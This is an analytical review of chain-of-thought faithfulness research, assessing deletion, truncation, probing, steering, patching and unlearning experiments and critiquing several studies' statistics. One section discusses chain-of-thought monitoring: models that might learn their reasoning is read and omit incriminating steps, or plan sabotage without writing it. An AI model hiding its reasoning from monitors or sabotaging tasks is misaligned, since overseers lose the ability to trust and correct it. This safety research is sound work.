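Many experiments let the model keep writing after the edit. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), the experimenters replace one step with a contradictory one and have the model generate the later steps again. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) does the same when it defines whether a step is necessary. If *q* is the question, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are the original steps and *f* is the process that turns them into an answer, the comparison is between

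*a* = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ, *s*ₖ₊₁, …, *s*ₙ) and *a*\* = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*′ₖ, *s*\*ₖ₊₁, …, *s*\*ₘ).

Only step *k* was edited by hand, but the later steps may also differ in content and number. If the two answers match, the new steps may have replaced what the edit destroyed. These steps played no part in the original run, just as Billy's rock hits the bottle only when Suzy doesn't throw hers. In that case, the experiment has added a causal path to the reasoning it was meant to measure.

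The same model can belong in different rows of the table depending on whether it may write more before answering. Suppose it can't multiply 47 by 86 internally. If it has to answer at once, it needs the calculation it has already written. If it can keep writing, it has a backup, because it can write the calculation again. It still needs written reasoning, but not the particular passage that the experimenter damaged.

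Keeping the later steps fixed prevents the model from redoing the deleted work in writing, but those steps may still contain the deleted result. If the experimenter deletes 47 × 6 = 282 and leaves the line that adds 282 to 3,760, the model can still read the number there. The deleted step then looks unnecessary, even if it was essential when the model wrote it. Deleting the later steps removes these copies but can lead the model to redo the work. One compromise is to delete the step and everything that carries its result, then ask for an answer immediately, although the model could still re-derive the result internally.

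Researchers with access to a model's internal state can sometimes hold one route fixed directly, as Halpern does with Billy's rock. Bürger and colleagues had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then added the patient's sex to the record, but kept the internal state from the existing reasoning fixed and recomputed only the answer. This affected the answer about 7 percent as much as including the patient's sex from the start. Most of the influence of the patient's sex must therefore have passed through the reasoning process, even though they found that the text almost never showed it.

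### Redundancy as an excuse

When an edit to the written reasoning fails to change the answer, anyone who wants to believe that the reasoning matters can suggest that it was redundant and the model had another route. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) concedes that redundant reasoning would look decorative when researchers remove single steps, but uses a numerical bound to argue that redundancy can't explain its most extreme results. Whether or not that bound holds, it is fair to object that redundancy is a convenient explanation. A claim of redundancy should identify the other route and predict which combined edit would change the answer, and the claim is wrong if that edit leaves the answer unchanged.

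*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes backup components in neural networks that take over when researchers disable the ones that normally do a job, which is a form of preemption. Mueller had not found an established case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He writes that when several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them measurably changes the result.

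If routes in the text work this way, researchers can detect them by measuring the answer's probability as well as whether the answer changes. Suppose the probability of 4,042 is 99 percent with both calculations, 95 percent with either one and 30 percent with neither. Deleting one calculation would lower the probability slightly, even if the most likely answer stayed the same. If the two routes were perfectly redundant, deleting one would not change the probability at all, so a constant probability doesn't prove that the text is unused, though it does remove one reason to think the text is used.

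The case for idleness is strong when several results agree across many similar questions:

- The model gives the same answer, with about the same probability, before it has written anything.
- Removing steps in groups doesn't lower that probability.
- A complete false derivation, in which every step supports another answer, doesn't lower it either.
- The model shows no sign of new work after these edits, such as corrections or longer reasoning.

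Someone could propose that the model has an internal backup, like the Smart Rock, that silently corrects every edit. No behavioral result could refute this, so it needs evidence from inside the model. Without that evidence, the simpler explanation is that the answer does not depend on the chain of thought.

A model's failure to answer correctly without written reasoning is evidence that the reasoning isn't idle. Bürger and colleagues treat written reasoning as necessary if the model, when it has to respond immediately, gives the target answer with a probability below 1 percent. The model then can't have had the answer ready and written the reasoning only to justify it. This shows that the model needed to write something, but not that it needed each step or even the content of the text. Since filler tokens help some recent models, a comparison with filler of the same length would help separate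 the effect of the content from that of the extra computation.

### Why a monitor may care only about need

The difference between an idle text and a used text with a backup matters a great deal for explaining a particular decision, but it may matter much less for catching a model that hides its intentions. In both cases, the model could leave out the incriminating reasoning and still reach its goal. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might learn that people read its reasoning, or that a training penalty on length might lead it to skip important steps. A text that the model uses but does not need offers little protection against either problem.

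Removal experiments can't detect whether a model uses its written reasoning, but this isn't a serious flaw for monitoring. The question there is whether the model could do the task without writing, and removing all the text tests that directly. Removing single steps is less useful, because a model that writes out two routes to the answer can do without either one but not both. If the model redoes its work in new text, a monitor can read that text too.

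However, a model's reasoning isn't always monitorable, even when the model needs it to reach the answer. In the thyroid experiment, Bürger and colleagues looked at correct diagnoses that Qwen3-8B could almost never give without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of them, and a field in the record labeled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. One possible explanation is that the model applied different normal ranges for men and women without saying so.

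Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish between needing written reasoning to reach an answer and needing it to process the property being monitored. A model might have to write out a long plan for a software task but decide to sabotage it without writing anything. Even when the influence works through the reasoning, as the patient's sex mostly did, it can be spread thinly over many steps about other things. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the model has to devote a long enough unbroken stretch of processing mainly to the monitored property. They didn't test that condition, although they think an earlier study with nearly perfect monitoring probably met it. Their own experiments used harmless medical and sports questions and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how much a frontier model needs to write to plan something dangerous.

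## Experiments that remove reasoning steps singly and together

Anyone who can query a model can delete sentences from its reasoning and ask for the answer again, so this experiment works even on closed models. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty ran it on 16 models and up to six tasks, for one or two dollars per model and task. The tasks were judging whether movie reviews are positive or negative, solving GSM8K word problems, sorting news stories into four topics, and answering medical, commonsense and science questions.

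### One sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty had each model reason step by step and give an answer, then split the reasoning into sentences. They asked the question again in new prompts that included the reasoning with one sentence removed, only one sentence of it, or all the sentences in random order. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that led to the original answer when included alone. The overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), which equals 1 when removing any one sentence changes the answer and no sentence alone leads to the original answer.

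The table gives percentages for seven of the models. "Shuffled" is how often the answer changed when the sentences were in random order.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Reviews: shuffled | Word problems: necessity | Word problems: sufficiency | Word problems: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 22 | 4.8 | 88.7 | 2.4 |
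| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 19 | 1.4 | 90.9 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 38 | 28.4 | 70.5 | 27 |
| Grok 4, reasoning mode | 1.4 | 96.8 | 7.7 | 15.7 | 83.1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distill, 32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | not tested | 91.3 | 5.7 | not tested |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 91 | 87.5 | 1.7 | 84 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, while o4-mini (a small reasoning model from OpenAI) and the DeepSeek distills reason genuinely. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. This explanation is partly circular, because they classify Grok 4's reasoning mode as lacking such training based on how it behaved in their tests, and xAI has not said how it was trained. They also count the distills as trained by reinforcement learning, although these models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

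The sufficiency test doesn't isolate what a reasoning sentence contributes, because the prompt also contains the question. GPT-5.4 reached its original verdict with 98.2 percent of the sentences when each was given on its own, but it could have done so from the review alone.

The necessity test can miss steps that mattered because it leaves the later steps in place. The study's opening example, an 11-step analysis of a medical case, ends with "Answer: B", which remains in the model's input when any earlier step is removed.

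A model can need its reasoning even when step necessity is low. Kimi K2.5 solved 2 percent of the word problems without reasoning and 96 percent with it, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only about 1 percent of the time. If the accuracy figures are right, the reasoning as a whole was indispensable. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern scaffolding and write that the structure of the reasoning helps but its content doesn't. Single deletions can't show that, since the remaining sentences may contain the same content as the missing one. To show it, Basu and Chakraborty would have had to keep the structure and replace all of the content.

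The accuracy figures may not be right, however. When given the problem and a single sentence of its reasoning, Kimi gave its original answer 90.9 percent of the time. Its chains averaged 5.5 sentences, and most of those sentences presumably didn't state the answer. A model that can do this should solve far more than 2 percent of the problems without any reasoning attached.

### Scores worse than guessing

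Without reasoning, Kimi judged only 3 percent of the reviews correctly, and in a follow-up with three differently worded prompts it got none right. Guessing would get about half right, and a model that always picks the wrong one of two labels must be able to identify the right one. A simpler explanation is that Kimi often returned no readable answer and the scoring program counted this as an error, although Basu and Chakraborty take the follow-up as proof that the output format didn't cause the low accuracy.

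The same fault could explain o4-mini's scores. When o4-mini saw a review and one sentence of its own reasoning about it, it gave its original verdict 1.6 percent of the time. If every output had contained a verdict, o4-mini would have reversed itself in the other 98.4 percent. Suppose that a share *u* of the outputs were unreadable, that the program counted them as changed answers, and that o4-mini guessed in the rest, matching its original verdict half the time. Then 0.016 = (1 − *u*) × 0.5, so *u* is about 97 percent. If o4-mini did better than guessing, *u* would be higher. Reasoning models can produce empty outputs when they use up their token limit on hidden reasoning, though the study doesn't establish that this happened.

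Basu and Chakraborty's program finds an answer by rules such as taking the last number or the last sentiment word, but they give no rule for outputs that contain no such answer. They report fixing one scoring fault, in which the program mistook topic words that Claude Opus mentioned in passing for its answers on the news stories. The fix raised Claude's accuracy from 27 to 86 percent and cut its step necessity from 73 to 3.5 percent. A scoring error can therefore make reasoning look essential when it would look decorative under correct scoring.

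The 32B DeepSeek distill's results on the news stories are also hard to believe. It kept its original topic 32 percent of the time when given one sentence of its reasoning, but only 17 percent when given all but one sentence. Random guessing among the four topics would give 25 percent.

Shuffling the reasoning removes nothing, yet for 11 of the 13 models with both results on the reviews, it changed the answer at least as often as deleting a sentence did. Much of the measured necessity may therefore come from asking the model again in a new prompt, or from the awkwardness of the edited text, rather than from the missing sentence. The study lacks the obvious control of attaching the complete reasoning in its original order.

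Another study found almost the opposite for closely related models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted 698 single steps from DeepSeek-R1's chains on GSM8K, and none of the deletions changed a right answer to a wrong one. For a 7-billion-parameter distill, 4.4 percent did, compared with 91 to 93 percent for the larger distills that Basu and Chakraborty tested. The models and prompts differ, and Zhai and colleagues may have had a separate model give the answers, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

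### The argument from a thousand routes

The very low scores are more believable, and Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection that those models might have several routes to the answer. Suppose a model has *k* independent routes, each sufficient by itself. They reason that deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of the routes, so

step necessity ≤ 1/*k*, and therefore *k* ≤ 1/(step necessity).

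GPT-5.4's necessity on the reviews was 0.1 percent. The paper concludes that redundancy can't explain this result, because the model would need at least 1,000 independent routes to a two-way judgment, which is absurd.

Their inequality implies the reverse. It says that *k* is at most 1,000, which is true of a model with two routes, or one.

The premise is also wrong, because the share of routes that a deletion disrupts doesn't equal the probability that the answer changes. If the text contains two complete calculations of 47 × 86, deleting a step from one disrupts half of the routes, but the answer stays at 4,042 because the other is intact. Two routes are therefore enough to reduce step necessity to zero. For the reviews, a model always has a possible second route because the review is still in the prompt.

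A necessity of 0.1 percent also rests on very few changed answers. GPT-5.4 wrote about seven sentences per review, which gives roughly 3,000 deletions, and its answer changed in about three of them. Almost no single sentence was indispensable, which could be true of either idle or redundant text.

The comparison with direct answers is better evidence. Reasoning lowered DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on the reviews by one point and Claude's by five, so these models evidently didn't need to reason to judge a review. They might still have used the reasoning when they had it.

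Basu and Chakraborty's artificial tasks fit the redundancy explanation fairly well. Some of their invented reviews contained a single clue, and others conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Claude's step necessity was 3 percent with one clue and 35 percent with conflicting clues. DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 8 to 28 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 18 to 30 percent. Sentences of reasoning about a single clue tend to repeat it, whereas conflicting clues put different evidence in different sentences, so losing one matters more. But the model's verdict on a mixed review is also less certain, so a harmless edit might have changed it too.

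### Removing several steps at once

An experimenter has to remove steps in groups to distinguish redundant text from idle text. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, did this with five open-weight reasoning models of up to 20 billion parameters. They kept only math problems that a model solved with reasoning but got wrong in at least four of five attempts when it had to answer immediately. This filter excludes most cases in which the text could have been idle, but a problem that a model can solve 40 percent of the time without reasoning would still pass about a third of the time.

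Nikankin and colleagues also edited single steps by deleting a step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or replacing the model's internal activity for that step with an average taken from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these edits had no meaningful effect, which they attribute to redundancy. Their earlier finding that the models usually failed without any reasoning supports this explanation.

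In their main analysis, they first removed every step that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it. On HARP, a set of competition math problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distill could still answer reliably from the remaining steps in only 938 of 2,808 chains, while GPT-OSS-20B could do so in 2,430 of 3,578. Deleting these steps one at a time would have hidden how much they mattered together, because each statement of the answer can stand in for the others. The deletions probably removed some final calculations as well as repeated answers.

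In the chains that passed this check, the researchers found the shortest opening from which the model got the right answer at least four times out of five. They then deleted steps from this opening until no more could be removed without lowering the model's accuracy below that level or making the text too unlikely. On average, 18 to 31 percent of the opening's steps remained, although most steps had been dispensable while the rest of the chain was in place. Steps that can substitute for each other would produce this pattern, since each matters only once the other is gone. If the steps had no effect on the answer, the model would still get it right however many were removed.

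The order of deletion mattered less than one might expect. Nikankin and colleagues got the smallest cores in most settings when they ranked steps by their influence on later text, as measured inside the model. Random order left 22 to 33 percent of the steps. A ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could only read the text, did worse than random order and left 31 to 43 percent.

A chain can include steps that look significant but turn out to be removable without being unfaithful, although Nikankin and colleagues suggest that this is a form of unfaithfulness. In one of their published chains, a boy is saving for a bicycle, and the model adds up his birthday money: "50 plus 35 is 85, and then 85 plus 15 is 100." The next sentence repeats that he has $100, which makes the addition removable, but the model may have needed the addition to write that sentence.

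Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, define a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's answer. They searched for minimal cores in reasoning chains from four models, including GPT-5, on six sets of math, science and commonsense questions. Their procedure starts from the full chain and repeatedly deletes whichever step does the least harm, stopping when every further deletion would change the answer. On average, it removed 46 percent of the steps.

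The researchers acknowledge that single deletions understate the importance of steps that can substitute for each other. This limits their finding that the top three steps account for 65 percent of all measured necessity. They calculated that share from single deletions, so it omits any support that redundant steps provide together.

The size of a core could help test whether a model uses its written reasoning. If the model did not use the text, the procedure could delete every step and leave an empty core. The reported cores averaged between three and seven steps, which suggests that the models needed something in the text. But problems with the results make this evidence hard to rely on. The procedure deletes a step only if the answer stays the same, so every core should preserve the answer, yet the cores did so only 86 percent of the time. In one comparison, the procedure kept 50 percent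 of the text and removed 47 percent, but these figures should add up to 100. It is also surprising that GPT-5, which can reason privately before it replies, needed about four written steps for a grade-school word problem.

Comparing against random deletion is still informative despite these problems. When Chowdhury and Manocha removed 40 percent of the steps at random, the answer survived 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when their procedure chose the steps, so the steps were not interchangeable. Random order worked much better for Nikankin and colleagues because they checked the answer after every deletion and put back any step that mattered.

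Cores also helped other models, which reached the original model's answer 85 percent of the time when given a core and 64 percent of the time when given a random selection of the same length. The cores evidently contain information that a reader can use, but this result does not establish whether the model that wrote them used it.

### One step in two contexts

Testing every group of steps is impractical because a chain of *n* steps has 2ⁿ subsets. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative that needs fewer tests. As Basu and Chakraborty describe it, the paper's True Thinking Score measures each step's effect twice, once with the other steps intact and once with them damaged, and averages the sizes of the two effects.

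Testing a step in the damaged context can reveal that it is redundant. In the earlier example, the right answer has a probability of 99 percent with two calculations in the text, 95 percent with one and 30 percent with neither. Damaging one calculation lowers the probability by only 4 points if the other is intact, but by 65 points if the other is already damaged. In a single chain, by comparison, the model might need every step to get from 30 to 99 percent.

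| Role of the step | Effect with other steps intact | Effect with other steps damaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of one of two routes | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.345 |
| Part of a single chain | 0.69 | 0 | 0.345 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average distinguishes the idle step from the others, but it is the same for a redundant step and an indispensable one. Reporting the two effects separately is therefore more informative.

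A large effect in the damaged context doesn't prove that the model used the step in its original run. A sentence that only announces the answer would also have a large effect there, because the model could copy it. Conversely, both effects could be zero for a step the model used, if an internal backup compensates for its removal.

When a model fails a task without any reasoning, experiments that remove or damage groups of steps can therefore show that text is redundant rather than idle. They can't show this for the movie reviews, because models can judge those without reasoning.

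### Text written after the model could answer

Truncation also removes a group of steps, but always from the end. Lanham and colleagues (2023) used it on chains of about four sentences. Today's reasoning models write far longer chains. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer.

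Zhai and colleagues got higher figures with a different measure. They cut each correct chain after every step, ended the model's thinking there and asked for the answer. If *N* is the number of steps and *k*\* is the earliest cut that gives the right answer, they define redundancy as

ρ = 1 − *k*\*/*N*.

The experiment tested four models on GSM8K and on MATH-500 competition problems, using 1,880 correct chains. Average redundancy ranged from 61 to 93 percent. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median chain needed only its first step. The same was true of an 86-step chain about the domain of a logarithm.

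These percentages don't show how much the early steps contributed, because the shortest text Zhai and colleagues tested was one step long. If a model can solve a problem with no reasoning at all, *k*\* is still 1. The logarithm problem would therefore have a redundancy of 98.8 percent whether or not the model needed the first step.

The models often seem to have solved the problem themselves. When GPT-4o mini read the same openings, measured redundancy fell to between 31 and 60 percent, including a drop from 91 to 31 percent for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500. If Qwen3's first steps had contained the solution, another model should have been able to use them as well. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is good at reading its own style, but it may instead have been able to solve many of these problems with little or no written help.

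Their definition also biases redundancy estimates upward because it counts the first correct answer, even if the model would have answered wrongly at the next cut. A long chain gives the model dozens of chances to answer correctly by luck.

Zhai and colleagues distinguish between two questions about a late step: whether writing it was a waste, and whether the model still needs it to reach the right answer. They measure only the second. The answers differ most clearly for checking. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 90 of 100 problems, and checking its work fixes five of the other ten. Of the 95 chains that end correctly, 90 contain checks that changed nothing, and those checks would look redundant in a truncation test. But without checking, the model would solve only 90 problems. Because the researchers study only correct chains, their sample includes all the unnecessary checks but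 leaves out the problems the model got wrong because it stopped too soon.

Min and colleagues tested a rule that ends the reasoning as soon as successive trial answers agree. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, it cut 88 percent of the tokens, close to the share of steps that Zhai and colleagues found redundant for the same model and problem set, but accuracy fell from 94.4 to 57.0 percent. Zhai and colleagues chose each cut using the right answer, which a stopping rule doesn't have. When they instead stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended in the same number, its accuracy also fell, from 72.5 to 32.5 percent.

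Some of the late text does appear unnecessary. Min and colleagues designed a more conservative stopping rule, which first requires the reasoning to become repetitive and then requires the trial answer to be stable and confident. It cut token use by an average of 26.2 percent across five models and five sets of problems, with no overall loss of accuracy. That is well below 41 to 52 percent, though a conservative rule will miss some chances to stop.

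Zhai and colleagues also claim to prove that models overthink because their training rewards right answers regardless of length. In their mathematical model, each attempt at progress succeeds with probability *p*, and a solution needs *K* successes. They conclude that no policy with a finite expected stopping time can be optimal. But a policy that keeps trying until it has *K* successes and then stops always solves the problem, in *K*/*p* attempts on average. Writing more text after that point doesn't change the reward.

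### The gaps that deletion leaves

Deleting steps leaves only the model's own words, but the result can still be text that the model would be unlikely to write. It may refer to a quantity that was never introduced, or jump from the setup of a problem to its last line. As with filler, a changed answer could come from the lost content or from the odd text, and an unchanged answer could mean that the model filled in the missing content.

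Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge this in their theorem about the score, which holds only if the model treats the shortened text as genuine reasoning. They cite consistent results from shuffling as evidence that models don't compensate for missing steps. But shuffled reasoning is also unfamiliar, so a model could react to both edits in the same way. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that a step has an effect if removing it changes a fixed answer.

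Nikankin and colleagues tried to limit the problem by measuring how natural the shortened text was. They used perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text more surprising. If *q* is the question, *c* the full chain, *T* the shortened text and *a* a bare statement of the answer, their measure is

attainability = 1 − [PPL(*T* | *q*) − PPL(*c* | *q*)] / [PPL(*a* | *q*) − PPL(*c* | *q*)].

It equals 1 if the shortened text is no more surprising than the full chain, and 0 if it is as surprising as the answer given without any reasoning. They required at least 0.8, which is fairly loose because a bare answer to a hard problem can be very surprising. For example, if the full chain had a perplexity of 2 and the bare answer 12, a shortened text with a perplexity of 4 would pass.

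Thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 gave similar results, but the cores grew when Nikankin and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99. They believe the extra steps only keep the text natural and don't help the model reach the answer. As a control, researchers could delete empty remarks such as "Let me think" from the same parts of the chain to test how much the gaps themselves matter. If this changed the answer nearly as often as deleting a calculation did, the gaps would explain most of the effect.

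## Checks that look inside the model instead of editing the text

Deleting or falsifying a step can leave the model with text it would not have written. Some researchers avoid this by leaving the written reasoning unchanged and instead reading the model's internal activity, changing that activity while the model runs, or altering its weights. These methods need access to the weights, so nearly all the results come from small open models. The methods also have their own side effects.

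### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether models have an answer ready before they begin to reason. The experiments used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a short logic puzzle, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

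The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the colon. This activity is a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for training questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for those it answered no, and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = μ(yes) − μ(no).

This probe predicts the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the model's activity points in the direction of *w*. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

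Cox and colleagues also edited the reasoning of the same models, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. One edit replaced the reasoning with "...". For the other, GPT-5 changed a few words so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. These are averages over the five models:

| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answer changed by "..." | Answer changed by false reasoning |
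|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78%, 80% | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 86%, 86% | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 72%, 82% | 0.91 | 24% | 36% |
| Logic puzzles | 69%, 78% | 0.75 | 6% | 32% |

The probe did best on the two tasks where reasoning barely improved accuracy and worst on the logic puzzles, where reasoning helped. This agrees with the evidence from text edits that models depend less on their reasoning when questions are easy for them.

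The "..." edit fits less well. Judging by the accuracy figures on the logic puzzles, removing the reasoning should have turned at least a tenth of the right answers wrong, but only 6 percent changed. The edited prompts still contained four worked examples with full reasoning, which may have helped. On sports, Gemma 2 9B changed more answers than its accuracy figures predict. It got 78 percent right without reasoning and 89 percent with it, so at least (0.78 + 0.89 − 1)/0.89, or 75 percent, of the answers it got right with reasoning should have survived the removal. Only 48 percent did, which is about what guessing would give, probably because the dots confused the model.

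### An early inclination

On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly and removing the reasoning rarely changed it, but false reasoning changed it 68 percent of the time. A model that ignored its text would have kept its answer. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but can still abandon it. This interpretation is reasonable, and it implies that the models can reach an answer either internally or through the text. When false reasoning made the two conflict, the models usually followed the text, but this doesn't show which route they used in the unedited run.

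A probe can also predict answers well even when the reasoning decides some of them. Suppose a model initially leans toward the right answer on 80 of 100 questions, and its reasoning corrects 15 of the other 20. A probe that detects the initial leaning perfectly will predict 85 of the final answers, missing only the 15 that the reasoning changed. With an AUC of 0.996, there can be few such corrections, but with the scores on sports and logic, they could be common.

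The probe may detect something other than a leaning toward an answer. Cox and colleagues themselves think their probes detect general concepts, such as "impossible", rather than a stored answer. For example, one question describes a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. The model could register the clash between the phone and the war at once and still use its reasoning to turn that into an answer. A better test would use questions on which the model's immediate and reasoned answers differ, and check which one the probe predicts.

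### Pushing the model toward an answer

To test whether the direction *w* affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activations at every token the model wrote. For comparison, they added vectors of the same size in random directions at right angles to *w*. Adding the multiple of *w* changed more answers than adding the random vectors in every combination of model and task.

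The random pushes also changed many answers. Their effect leveled off near 50 percent, as it would if the model were guessing between two options. Strong pushes also made many replies unreadable. Changing a model's activity can therefore disrupt it much as strange text can.

The researchers argue that steering acts on the answer without going through the written reasoning. Their main evidence is replies that state true premises and then draw the wrong conclusion. In one, the model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest. But the researchers were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, so they acknowledge that they may simply have forced the final choice.

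Such replies were also a minority. GPT-5 mini put 40 of 200 randomly sampled steered replies with wrong answers in this category. Another 47 contained a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it. One steered model, for example, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In these cases the false premise may have led the model to its answer, which would mean that the written reasoning mattered. A further 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which makes it hard to argue that steering generally left the models' ability to reason intact. To test whether steering changed the answer directly or through the written reasoning, researchers could paste the steered reasoning, without its conclusion, into an unsteered copy of the model.

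Steering GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model in the study, had almost no more effect than random pushes, even on anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. Whatever the cause, a probe can find information that has little influence on the answer. Jia and Mu had the same difficulty when they steered along a single direction from their probes. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues' finding that internal activity encodes how important a step is does not by itself show that this information affects the answer.

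### Replacing the activity behind the reasoning

Patching tests the reasoning more directly by leaving the words in place and replacing the model's internal activity at those words. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with only half a billion parameters. They ran each question with and without reasoning, copied activity from the run without reasoning into the reasoning tokens of the other run, and measured how far the log probability of a fixed answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning.

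If Δ₁ is the drop from patching the reasoning and Δ₂ the drop from patching other tokens, with any rise counted as zero, their score is

influence = max(0, Δ₁ − Δ₂) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂).

Four of the eight test items scored 0, including both questions about which country has Paris as its capital. The highest score was 0.56, on a puzzle about who is oldest. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypass is the dominant pattern, although four of the arithmetic and logic items reached the maximum score of 1 at certain layers.

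Their results don't support that conclusion. A score of 0 means only that patching the reasoning lowered the answer's log probability no more than patching other parts of the prompt, such as the question. If both lowered it by 5, the score would be 0 even though patching the reasoning had made the answer about 150 times less likely.

A more basic problem is that the published prompts already contain a line such as "Final answer: France" after the reasoning. If the program scored the answer after that line, the model could copy it, or was in effect being tested on whether it would write the answer twice. The published probabilities suggest something of this kind, since the model gave "France" a log probability of −12.3, or about one in 220,000, even though the text had just called Paris the capital of France. The reasoning also came from a fixed script, so the experiment provides little evidence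 about how the model uses its own reasoning.

Patching can put the model in an unfamiliar internal state. The run without reasoning has no tokens that correspond to the reasoning, so patching gives the reasoning sentences activations that came from other words. This combination would never arise in normal use. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), which used patching on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, lists avoiding unfamiliar inputs as an advantage of the method, but patching only avoids unfamiliar text. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues saw signs of the internal problem on two items, where patching random tokens caused large drops.

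### Removing a step from the weights

When an experimenter deletes "Refract means to bend light" from a chain of thought, the fact remains in the model's weights, so the model can supply it again. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by removing the fact from the weights, a process called unlearning.

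In one check, researchers have the model write out its reasoning, then split that reasoning into sentences. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model to assign lower probability to the sentence's content words, while keeping its predictions on four unrelated sentences nearly unchanged. Each copy then answers the original question without reasoning. If any copy's answer changes, they count the whole chain as faithful.

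The model is given no altered text, so it has no foreign sentence to ignore and no inserted mistake to repair. A changed answer suggests that the model wrote down facts it also uses when it answers immediately. It can't show that the answer depends on the written reasoning, because that reasoning isn't in the model's input during the test. The test therefore measures something closer to faithfulness than to dependence, and faithfulness is what an experimenter would need to know about in a model that adds 5 and 3 internally and then writes out the sum. However, Tutek and colleagues test only factual questions, because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. They also use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, which excludes the cases where reasoning changed the answer.

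The researchers tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer in 22 to 71 percent of cases. In 12 of 16 comparisons, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the text did, so the researchers suggest that text edits may underestimate faithfulness. To check for side effects, they asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set. It gave the same answers as before at least about 95 percent of the time.

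Even this small effect matters because a change after any one sentence is enough. The chains averaged about five sentences. If unlearning a sentence changes an unrelated answer 4 percent of the time, and the changes are independent, the chance of at least one change across five sentences is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent.

### Unlearning the wrong sentence

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, measured these side effects directly. They repeated the experiment but had the model unlearn either an unrelated sentence of similar length or the original step with its words in random order. One model had correctly chosen eyeglasses as an object that refracts light, but changed its answer after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

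For Llama 3 8B, answers changed at the following rates. The figures for inserted mistakes come from Tutek and colleagues.

| Questions | Inserted mistake | Unlearned step | Unlearned unrelated sentence | Unlearned shuffled step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 16% | 41% | 22% | 27% |
| OpenBookQA | 18% | 43% | 24% | 29% |
| Sports | 30% | 27% | 17% | 19% |
| StrategyQA | 32% | 34% | 25% | 23% |
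| Average | 24% | 36% | 22% | 25% |

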